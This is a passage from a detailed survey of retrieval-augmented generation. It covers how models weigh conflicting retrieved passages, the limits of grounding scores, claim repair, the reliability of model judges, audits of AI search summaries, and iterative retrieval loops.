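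| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The stronger effect of paraphrases contradicts the reasoning of the worked example, since ten paraphrases of a page are still one page. Llama-3.1-70B, the only model that Naphade describes in this detail, was influenced more by distinct pages when there were only one or two, but more by paraphrases as the number grew. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the questions have fewer than five paragraphs on each side on average, while paraphrases can number up to ten, so the paraphrased sets may often have been longer. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference to the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no".

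When the context already held a paragraph on each side, repetition had less effect and the models needed more evidence before they changed their answers. With Llama-3.1-70B, distinct pages again had more effect than paraphrases, though in smaller models paraphrases sometimes still had more. Naphade concludes that a RAG system should deliberately fetch dissenting pages and remove duplicates. Searching for the opposite answer does seem an easy safeguard, at least for questions whose answer has an obvious opposite.

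Extra passages can also make a model less likely to follow a single false one. In ClashEval, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer from memory for a wrong document in 58% of cases, and adding four related documents cut this to 38%. But the added documents also made the models worse at using a correct document, and the share of cases in which Claude Opus used one fell from 90% to 78%.

### Named sources

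In the worked example, the register beats three pages because it is more reliable. Naphade's paragraphs did not show where they came from, so the models could not have taken their sources into account. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) examined whether models use source information when they have it. They tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

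They used invented facts so that the models' memories could not interfere. They took 373 fictional people, places, organizations and other entities and changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, to an equally plausible value. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables that each differed in a single value. The model saw both tables and a question about that value, and chose answer A or answer B. They showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first table.

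The sources were fictional as well. A table might come from a civil registry, a newspaper called the *Melvidra News Press*, a person called Matthew Chen, or a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. Schuster and colleagues measured how much the names moved the model's choice:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{same tables without sources})$$

In a made-up example, a model gives A a probability of 55% with no sources, and 70% when A comes from the registry and B from the social media user. Its source preference (SP) for the registry is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for A based on the values themselves. Averaging over all the pairs of values gives one figure per model for each pair of source types.

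Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Government agencies ranked highest overall, then newspapers, then individuals, both named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

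When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, the models usually gave the same ranking that their choices had shown, and more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference contradicted its choices. A developer who wants to know which sources a model will follow should therefore test it on conflicting documents instead of relying on its stated preferences.

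These preferences are defensible, since registries are probably better than strangers at recording dates of birth. But they depend on the type of source, not on how much it knows about the subject, and Schuster and colleagues note that institutions can be captured by particular interests or drown out individuals who know better. They tested only invented facts, and the models had only the source to go on, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a source's name would weigh against a model's memory or a more detailed document.

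When no sources were named, there was no reason to prefer either table, so the right response was to decline. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, with or without named sources. Only Qwen2.5-32B without named sources (59%) and Qwen2.5-14B with them (56%) gave it more than 50%. Most of the models would therefore pick one of two equally supported facts, and a user who saw only the answer would not know that the tables disagreed.

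### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues then compared the most trusted type of source with the least trusted. A table from a government agency gave one value, and social media users gave a conflicting value in three different ways.

| How the social media value appeared | Average shift in preference | Value the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points | The users' |
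| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | The government's |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points | The users' |

Printing the same user's table twice reversed the preference in all 13 models, although it added no information. Naming a second user did add a source, but it moved the models by only 6 points when the table appeared once, and it added about 4 points to the effect of printing the table twice. The apparent majority effect therefore comes mostly from repeated text, and the models gave hardly any weight to whether the sources were independent.

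An instruction can reduce the problem. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This moved the models back towards the government value, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B fixed as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. The training minimized

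$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D\big(T(C_U)\,\|\,S(C_U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(T(C_U)\,\|\,S(C_R)\big)$$

where $T$ and $S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to A and B, $C_U$ is a prompt without repetition, $C_R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts. The second penalizes it for answering a prompt with a repeated table differently from how the teacher answers the plain one.

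The student was trained on newspapers and named people as sources, then tested on government agencies and social media users, which it had not seen in training. The test prompt also asked the model to consider the sources. Repeating a table with no source shifted the original model's preference between that table and the government's by 45.9 points. The same repetition shifted the student's preference by 9.55 points, a 79.2% reduction. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. When the repeated table was attributed to social media users instead of having no source, the reduction was 78.3%.

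That is a large improvement, but it comes from one small model choosing between two letters after reading tidy tables. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicate tables first would have achieved the same result here. Duplicates would be harder to remove from real pages, where a copied claim may be reworded and put in a new context. A system that discounts all agreement would make the opposite mistake, because a fourth independent page is enough to change the answer in the worked example.

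### Position and relevance

The order of conflicting passages seems to matter less. Naphade gave models one paragraph on each side and swapped their order. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the paragraph that agreed with it came first. Schuster and colleagues found that models that favoured passages in a particular position tended to show weaker source preferences, presumably because position already determined part of the choice. Even a small order effect can decide close cases, and it always pushes in the same direction if a system puts the highest-scoring passage first.

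Search chooses passages partly by relevance, meaning how closely they match the question. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hung-Ting Chen and colleagues as showing that models prefer the more relevant of two conflicting passages. If so, relevance counts both when the search ranks a passage and when the model reads it. An old article headed "Who are the world champions?" could then have an advantage at both steps over a match report that never uses the phrase.

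### Noticing a contradiction and reporting it

Sometimes a model should not choose between conflicting answers. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from passages that Wikipedia editors had marked as inconsistent. It has 253 questions, each with two passages that give different answers. For example, one passage says three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and the other says two. In about a third of the questions, the contradiction is implicit. One passage, for instance, reports 1,959 people aboard the *Lusitania* and 1,195 dead, and a reader has to subtract to see that this conflicts with the number of survivors in the other passage.

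Both passages come from Wikipedia and neither is more credible than the other, so Hou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it gave both versions, made the contradiction clear and did not favour either. People graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions. With an ordinary prompt, the best model, Llama-3-70B, was correct on 10% and GPT-4 on 6%. The typical error was to answer from one passage and ignore the other. Some models, Mistral-7B in particular, gave both answers and then explained why one was wrong. Swapping the order of the passages made no noticeable difference.

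The models could do much better when the prompt mentioned that the context might conflict. Llama-3-70B rose to 44%, with 60% on explicit contradictions and 18% on implicit ones, but GPT-4 rose only to 10%. When asked to find any contradiction, GPT-4 found and reasonably explained one in about 88% of cases. Naphade's newer models had a detection rate of nearly 90% when asked about conflict directly. So the models could mostly recognize a contradiction, but they seldom mentioned it when answering an ordinary question.

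A more recent test suggests that models still do this. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models read texts of about 1,000 words containing two conflicting facts, and they answered almost every question with one fact and no mention of the other. The prompt asked for only a full name, which made them less likely to mention the conflict. Without that request, the models reported more contradictions but still missed a large majority.

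Luo and colleagues asked for a short justification with each answer, where the models could mention a conflict between the document and what they had learned in training. About a third of the responses mentioned one. GPT-5.4 did so most often, and every model was much more likely to keep its correct answer when it mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the justification. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning, so the user would see only the document's false answer.

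Always asking a model to look for contradictions is risky because it may invent them. When Hou and colleagues edited the passages to agree and asked the models again whether there was a contradiction, GPT-4 correctly found none in only 44% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 48%. In the rest, they made up reasons why the passages conflicted. About a third of the questions that Cattan and colleagues collected had no conflict, and for questions like those, such a prompt could add a false controversy to a good answer. Real retrieval results can also mix several problems, so Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) consider ambiguous questions, misinformation and irrelevant documents together in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*.

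## Measuring whether an answer is grounded, and why a grounded answer can be wrong

To measure whether an answer is grounded, most methods split it into claims, which are single factual statements, and check each one against the passages. The score is then:

$$\text{grounding} = \frac{\text{claims the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Suppose someone asks today who the men's football world champions are, and the search returns only an article from 2023. The model answers: "Argentina are the world champions. They won the title in Qatar in 2022, beating France on penalties."

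| Claim | Does the 2023 article support it? | Is it true now? |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina are the world champions. | Yes | No |
| They won the title in Qatar in 2022. | Yes | Yes |
| They beat France on penalties. | Yes | Yes |

The answer scores 3/3, although the only claim that answers the question is false. A model that ignored the article and answered "Spain" from memory would score 0/1.

Adding the 2026 match report to the context doesn't solve the problem. If a claim passes whenever any passage supports it, both "Argentina are the champions" and "Spain are the champions" pass. If a claim fails whenever any passage contradicts it, both fail. Neither rule distinguishes the true answer from the false one, because the check compares the answer with the passages but not the passages with each other.

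### Four combinations of grounded and correct

Grounding and correctness can combine in four ways, depending on what the search finds and what the model does with it.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The search finds the match report and the model answers "Spain". | The search finds only the 2023 article and the model answers "Argentina". |
| Ungrounded | The search finds only the 2023 article and the model answers "Spain" from memory. | The search finds the match report and the model answers "Argentina" from memory. |

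Grounded but incorrect answers are the hardest for users to catch, because the cited page agrees with the answer.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test of whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above its search results, were correct and grounded. Oumi, which builds models for detecting unsupported claims, ran the study at the request of the New York Times. In early 2026 it ran hard factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA set through Google and assessed 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3. GPT-5 judged whether each overview contained the correct answer, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited text supported every claim.

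Of the overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were incorrect. An overview counts as correct if it answers the question, but it does not count as fully supported if even one detail is unsupported.

The cited text supported about two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews and about half in incorrect ones, so the share of supported claims was only a weak guide to whether an answer was right. Oumi had also run 158 of the questions in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews. On those questions, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94% with the newer model, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

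Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same result on a corrected version. A more serious problem is that nobody outside Google knows what text the model saw. If it read more than the overview cites, some of the claims Oumi counted as unsupported were grounded.

### The right answer with the wrong response

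The four combinations apply only to questions with one correct answer, and many conflicts involve questions without one. Cattan and colleagues therefore used CONFLICTS, their benchmark of 458 labelled questions, to test whether models respond as each of the five categories requires. Only five of the questions involve misinformation, so the results are very weak evidence of how models handle false pages.

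In 2025 they tested five models, one of them both with and without a reasoning step. For each search result, the model saw the web address, the title, Google's snippet, the publication date if there was one, and the most relevant 512 tokens of the page. It had to cite a result for every sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the responses on three measures:

- Grounding is the share of factual sentences that the search results support.
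- Answer recall is the share of responses that include the correct answer, for the 228 questions that have one.
- Appropriate response is the share that handle the conflict as its category requires.

They compared four prompts. The ordinary prompt contained only the question and the results. With the two-step prompt, the model predicted the category and then wrote a response using its prediction. With the combined prompt, it did both at once. The fourth prompt gave the model the experts' label. All figures in the table are percentages.

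| Model | Grounding, ordinary prompt | Answer recall, ordinary prompt | Appropriate, ordinary prompt | Appropriate, two-step | Appropriate, combined | Appropriate, given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 59.4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 90.5 | 87.7 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.5 | 90.8 | 62.0 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
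| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 92.1 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 96.2 | 90.8 | 68.3 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.3 |

With the ordinary prompt, more than 90% of sentences were grounded and most responses included the correct answer, but about a third of the responses were inappropriate. The response that gave two release dates for *Prison Break*, each with a citation, was grounded but inappropriate.

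Giving the models the conflict category raised the share of appropriate responses by about 24 points on average and hardly changed the other two measures. The models could therefore write a suitable response once given the category. The gains were smaller when the models had to identify it themselves. The two-step prompt added 9 points. Cattan and colleagues report a gain of 5.5 points from the combined prompt, though the figures in the table average 6.8. The models often misidentified the category, so many two-step responses started from the wrong one.

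The overall gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning also came entirely from questions with conflicting opinions, which make up a quarter of the set. The model responded appropriately to these 36% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 73% with the two-step prompt. The share of appropriate responses did not change on questions with complementary information, and it fell from 78% to 75% on questions with no conflict.

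Cattan and colleagues scored outdated information and misinformation together. For this category, the share rose only from 74% to 76%, and to 80% when the model had the label, which was the lowest result for any category with the label. A model that knows some sources are out of date must still decide which ones, and in a sample of failures the researchers read, it often hedged between old and new figures. The football question belongs to this category, so a better prompt might not help much with it.

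### Marked words, citations and partly covered questions

A single claim can mix supported and unsupported details, so span-level annotation, in which people mark the exact words at fault, is more precise than scoring whole claims. For *RAGTruth* (2024), Cheng Niu and colleagues had annotators mark spans in answers, news summaries and descriptions of data that six language models wrote. The annotators separated conflicts, which contradict the source text, from baseless information, which the source doesn't contain, and classed each as evident or subtle. A wrong number is an evident conflict, while a subtle one might replace a term with another that has different implications.

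The question-answering part of RAGTruth has 5,767 answers to 989 questions. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), annotators marked at least one span in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. These models are old, but researchers still use the annotations to train and test detectors. In these tests, precision is the share of characters flagged by the detector that the annotators had marked, and recall is the share of marked characters that the detector flagged.

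In RAGTruth, a "conflict" is between an answer and its source, not between two sources. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) notes that the dataset doesn't link the words of an answer to the matching words in the source. The annotations therefore can't show whether an answer followed one passage and ignored another that contradicted it.

Citation checks test whether the page cited for a sentence supports it, and a reader can repeat the check by opening the page. But the model chooses what to cite. If it cites the 2023 article for "Argentina are the champions", the sentence passes, and the match report isn't checked because the answer doesn't cite it. The grounding score in CONFLICTS relies on citations, which may be one reason it stayed above 90% even though so many responses handled the conflict badly.

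Retrieved documents may also cover only part of a question, and a single score per answer then doesn't show how the model handled the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a small pilot by Vahid Mohammadi, uses three-part questions and scores each part separately. The reference material covers one, two or all of the parts. One question asks whether a visa applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. If the material doesn't cover whether healthcare is free, the model should answer the other two parts and leave that one open.

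In November 2026, Mohammadi ran 30 such cases five times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and point out any gaps cut these figures to 0% and 6%. Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. For example, a model answered "no" when asked whether job sites allow bots, although the material stated only that many prohibit them.

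Mohammadi also tried RAGAS, a standard tool that scores the share of statements the context supports. All 20 responses he tested scored below the maximum, including five he had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counts anything the context doesn't state as unsupported, including "I don't have that information". A sentence such as "these two articles disagree" could lower the score for the same reason, since neither article is likely to mention the other. A developer who optimized for this score might train a system not to report conflicts. Part-by-part scoring doesn't penalize a response for admitting that information is missing, but Mohammadi's version treats the reference material as authoritative, so it doesn't test what happens when the material is wrong or contradicts itself.

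### What repair removes

Once a check has found an unsupported claim, the system can try to fix the answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways of doing so on RAGTruth. A Llama-2-13B model trained as a detector flagged 916 of 2,700 responses, which a set of rules split into 7,926 claims. Qwen-2.5-32B then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and the 3,014 claims that scored below 50% went on to repair.

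One source stated that a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. The response added an arrest date: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." Deleting this claim also removed the part the source supported. Replacing it substituted the source's own sentence, and rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison." If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the system tried a simpler method, with deletion as the last resort.

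Three language models, acting as judges, then checked the responses for unsupported content. The last three columns give the percentage of responses in which each judge found some.

| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6 | 91.4 | 99.2 |
| Deletion | 62.0% | 54.4 | 65.3 | 95.0 |
| Replacement | 71.6% | 61.9 | 69.1 | 96.4 |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 65.2 | 70.5 | 97.7 |

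All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion removed the most unsupported content but kept only 64.3% of the text, while rewriting kept 80.1%. A system can improve its grounding score by giving shorter answers, and Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the shorter answers were still useful. Keeping more text doesn't guarantee quality either. In a restaurant description, replacement swapped a claim about the ambiance for a source sentence about the menu, and the measure still counted the text as kept.

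Much of the deleted text may have been sound. Human annotators had marked only 40% of the claims that Qwen flagged and the researchers could match to the annotations. The annotators had found nothing wrong in 176 of the 916 responses, but the system edited 83.5% of those too, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text. Only 134 of the responses were answers to questions, and most of the others described structured data, so the figures for question answering alone are less certain.

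Repair also has the same weakness as the check. If the search finds only the 2023 article and the model answers "Spain" from memory, deletion would remove the correct answer, and replacement could insert "Argentina", which would be better grounded but wrong.

### How far to trust model judges

Most of these scores depend on a model judge, so we need to know how often judges agree with people and with each other. Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two judges each call 90% of answers grounded. Even if they judged at random, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

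$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two judges agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

In Mulakkayala and colleagues' study, kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. Kappa between each judge and the human labels on the unrepaired responses was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. The judges were much stricter than the human annotators. Qwen passed only 25.6% of the responses in which the annotators had marked no errors, and Gemma passed only 2.3%. These were hard cases because the detector had already flagged all of them, and the annotators may have missed some errors. Still, the estimated benefit of a repair method varied by a factor of up to about nine depending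 on the judge. The ranking of the methods is therefore much better established than the size of their benefit.

Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction the judge has to make. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand and agreed with his judge on 28 of them, a kappa of 0.89. He then added a verdict for answers that were right but included an extra unsupported claim. On a new sample, agreement fell to 18 of 30, with a kappa of 0.45, though some of the disagreements were his own mistakes. Clearer rules raised kappa to 0.52, and using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge raised it to 0.61.

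Changing the judge can change which model appears better. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the models' responses written without the added instruction, Haiku led Llama 3.1 8B by 10 points in the share of parts handled correctly. The lead disappeared when Sonnet 5.5 graded the same responses. Sonnet was generally stricter, and Haiku may also have been lenient towards its own answers, but the data can't separate these explanations. Mohammadi also cites a 2026 study of 21 judges by Justin Norman and colleagues, which found that raw agreement overstates reliability and that the ranking of judges changes from one benchmark to another.

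The judge in CONFLICTS matched human decisions about appropriate responses on 89 of 100 examples. Random errors at that rate would tend to shrink the measured gains, so the 24-point gain from giving the model the category is probably real. The smaller gains from the two-step and combined prompts are less certain, because judge bias toward the style of one prompt's responses could produce them. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded its own responses.

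### Audits of deployed assistants

Two audits of Google AI Overviews found very different shares of unsupported claims, which shows how much the method matters. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and split the overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. In 4.1% of cases the page contradicted or conflicted with the claim, and in the rest the text the researchers could retrieve did not address it. Webb's audit, from the same spring, found that about a third of claims were unsupported.

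The audits used different questions. Webb compared claims only with the text fragments that the overviews linked to, while Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected the whole page. A claim supported elsewhere on the page would therefore pass in their audit but could fail in Webb's.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also scored the credibility of the cited sites. These sites scored higher than the ordinary results on the same page, but their credibility had little relation to whether the claims matched their sources. Citing more credible pages would therefore not be enough to fix unsupported claims.

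The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists grade AI answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists rated 2,709 responses and found a significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%.

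The sourcing rating is the closest to a grounding score because it covers whether the cited source supports the claims. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of responses, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. But all four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%. An assistant's sourcing was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, as in Webb's comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3.

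The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants use their work, and they began each question by asking the assistant to use the broadcasters' content where possible. The EBU suggests that this may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters without linking to them. The models have also changed since then. At the time, ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's own tests, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025.

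Chatbots did better in a newer test. In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots and the AI summaries above search results on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the summaries did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

Unlike propaganda, old pages were often accurate when they were written. Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems in the EBU study. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. That claim could well have passed a check against the cited article. In May 2025, a few weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one response. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same response, so it already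 had the information it needed to correct its answer.

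## How repeated retrieval works and when it finds what one search missed

Another search would probably not have helped Copilot with Pope Francis, because its response already gave the date of his death. Repeated retrieval is for the opposite situation, in which the text that would answer the question never reached the model. Iterative systems differ in their details, but most of them follow the same steps:

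1. Search the collection. The first query is usually the user's question.
2. Read the passages that come back.
3. Update the working state, a short record of what the system has established and what is still missing.
4. Judge whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is, or if the system has used up its allowed number of rounds, write the answer.
5. Otherwise, write a new query for the missing information and return to step 1.

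A single-pass system does only the first two steps and then answers. The stopping rule is in step 4, and a mistake there can end the search too early or cause unnecessary rounds.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) illustrate the steps in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* with the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and the Wikipedia article retrieved for this question doesn't name the country.

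| Round | Query | What the search finds | Working state | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured? | An article about the roller coaster | Mack Rides made it. The company's country is missing. | Search again |
| 2 | What country is Mack Rides from? | An article about Mack Rides, a German company | The maker is German. Nothing is missing. | Answer "Germany" |

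A single search tends to miss the second article because the question doesn't mention Mack Rides. Suppose a search finds a piece of evidence 90% of the time when the query names the right thing and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the two outcomes are independent, one search on the question finds both pieces 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time, while two searches, the second naming Mack Rides, find both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why repeated retrieval should help most when the question leaves out a name that the search needs.

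### What triggers a search and what forms the query

Five well-known designs from 2022 to 2024 handle steps 4 and 5 differently.

| Design | When it searches again | What it searches with |
|---|---|---|
| IRCoT (2022) | After each sentence of reasoning | That sentence |
| Iter-RetGen (2023) | After each complete draft of the answer | The question and the whole draft |
| FLARE (2023) | When the model is unsure of its next sentence | A draft of that sentence |
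| Self-RAG (2023) | When the model writes a special marker that calls for a search | The question and what it has just written |
| Corrective RAG (2024) | When a separate model gives the retrieved passages low scores | Keywords from the question, sent to a web search |

In IRCoT, which Trivedi and colleagues proposed, a model reads the passages that match the question and writes one sentence of reasoning, such as "Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides". The system uses this sentence as the next query and adds the new passages to the old ones. The process repeats until a sentence contains "answer is" or eight steps have passed.

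Trivedi and colleagues compared this with a single search, using a GPT-3 model and 500 questions from each of four multi-hop datasets. Both methods could return at most 15 paragraphs. The loop found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the paragraphs needed to answer, depending on the dataset. Answers also improved on three datasets, by 7 to 13 points on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. On the fourth, IIRC, answers did not improve even though the loop found 21 points more of the evidence. GPT-3 did almost as well there without any documents, so it could probably answer many of the questions from its training.

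Iter-RetGen writes a complete draft, then searches again with the question and the draft together, which can help even when the draft's answer is wrong. *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about the height of the player who won the 2015 AFL Rising Star award in Australian football. The first search returned a passage that named the winner, Jesse Hogan, but not his height, and the model wrote 198 cm. Because the draft contained Hogan's name, the second search found a passage giving his height as 1.95 m, and the second draft used that figure.

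With $q$ for the question, $y_t$ for the draft after round $t$, $D$ for the search and $M$ for the model, each round computes

$$y_t = M\big(q,\; D(q, y_{t-1})\big)$$

Each round's passages replace those from the round before. The designer fixes the number of rounds in advance, so the method does not check whether the evidence is sufficient. Shao and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-003. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 65.5% after one round, 71.2% after two and 73.4% after four. On the two-hop questions of MuSiQue, it was 38.1% after one round, 41.0% after two and 40.8% after four. Across their six datasets, the second round generally brought the largest gain.

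FLARE and Self-RAG search only when a search seems necessary. As Tang and colleagues describe them, FLARE writes its answer sentence by sentence and searches when its confidence in the next sentence is low. Self-RAG is trained to write markers that indicate whether to search and that grade both the passages and its own text. These designs reduce the number of searches, but they depend on how well the model detects gaps in its knowledge. For example, a model that is confident Argentina holds the World Cup would not search to check whether that is still true.

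Corrective RAG moves this judgement to a small, separate model, which scores each retrieved passage from −1 to 1 for relevance to the question. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system trims the passages to their useful parts and answers from them. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both the trimmed passages and a web search.

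Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with free components and the small model Phi-3-mini. On 1,385 questions about obscure subjects, the rebuilt system answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 51.4% for a system that always used the top passage. The rebuilt system ran no second search, so the gain came from sorting and trimming the passages. When Yalavarthi added a Wikipedia search for the in-between cases, accuracy on those cases rose from 19.3% to 23.0%, but the reported accuracy over all questions fell to 53.2%. These figures are hard to reconcile, and each comes from a single run, so they are poor evidence for the second search.

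Yalavarthi also examined nine of the scoring model's decisions and found that it mostly checked whether the names in the question appeared in the passage. This check can catch a passage about the wrong person but can't distinguish a current passage from an outdated one about the same person.

### Training a model to search

A person decided how the loop runs in the designs above, although Self-RAG learns part of its behaviour. Search agents such as Search-R1 learn how to search through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, the agent searches and reasons without a fixed procedure and earns a reward if its final answer is correct.

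Tang and colleagues point out that a reward based only on the final answer doesn't show which searches were useful. If an agent runs four searches and answers correctly, all four get credit, even if the first had already found the answer. Some newer methods therefore reward individual steps. IGPO rewards each search for the information it adds, and TeaRAG also accounts for the search's efficiency. The agent has to learn to stop when another search is no longer worthwhile.

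Training an agent by rewarding correct answers requires questions with one known answer. The agent practices finding missing facts but has little incentive to report that its sources disagree, unless the training questions include such cases.

### Can a loop beat having all the evidence?

A loop may do better than a single search only because the single search was poor. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared a loop with a single pass that already had all the right passages. Eleven models answered 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops, drawn from research preprints, Wikipedia and PubChem, a database of chemicals. Each model answered every question without documents, with exactly the passages used to generate the question, and with a loop.

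The loop began with a search on the question, which returned ten passages. The model then wrote a partial answer and either searched again or finished, with up to five searches in total. It saw all ten passages from the latest search but at most two from each earlier one, to keep the context short. GPT-5-mini graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and also includes a further condition that the researchers ran on three of the models.

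| Model | No documents | All the right passages | Same passages, told to reason step by step | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5 | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 39.8 | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | not tested | 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 73.9 | not tested | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.0 | 72.5 | not tested | 82.3 |
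| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 71.7 | not tested | 80.9 |
| GLM 4.6 | 35.5 | 72.5 | not tested | 78.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.9 | 72.3 | not tested | 77.7 |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 32.3 | 72.6 | not tested | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1 | 53.5 | not tested | 70.4 |
| Mean of all 11 | 37.2 | 69.1 | not tested | 80.9 |

Every model did better with the retrieval loop than with all the right passages, by 12 points on average. There were 73 questions that no model answered correctly with the passages, and 21 with the loop. Astaraki and colleagues conclude that retrieving in stages often matters more than having ideal evidence.

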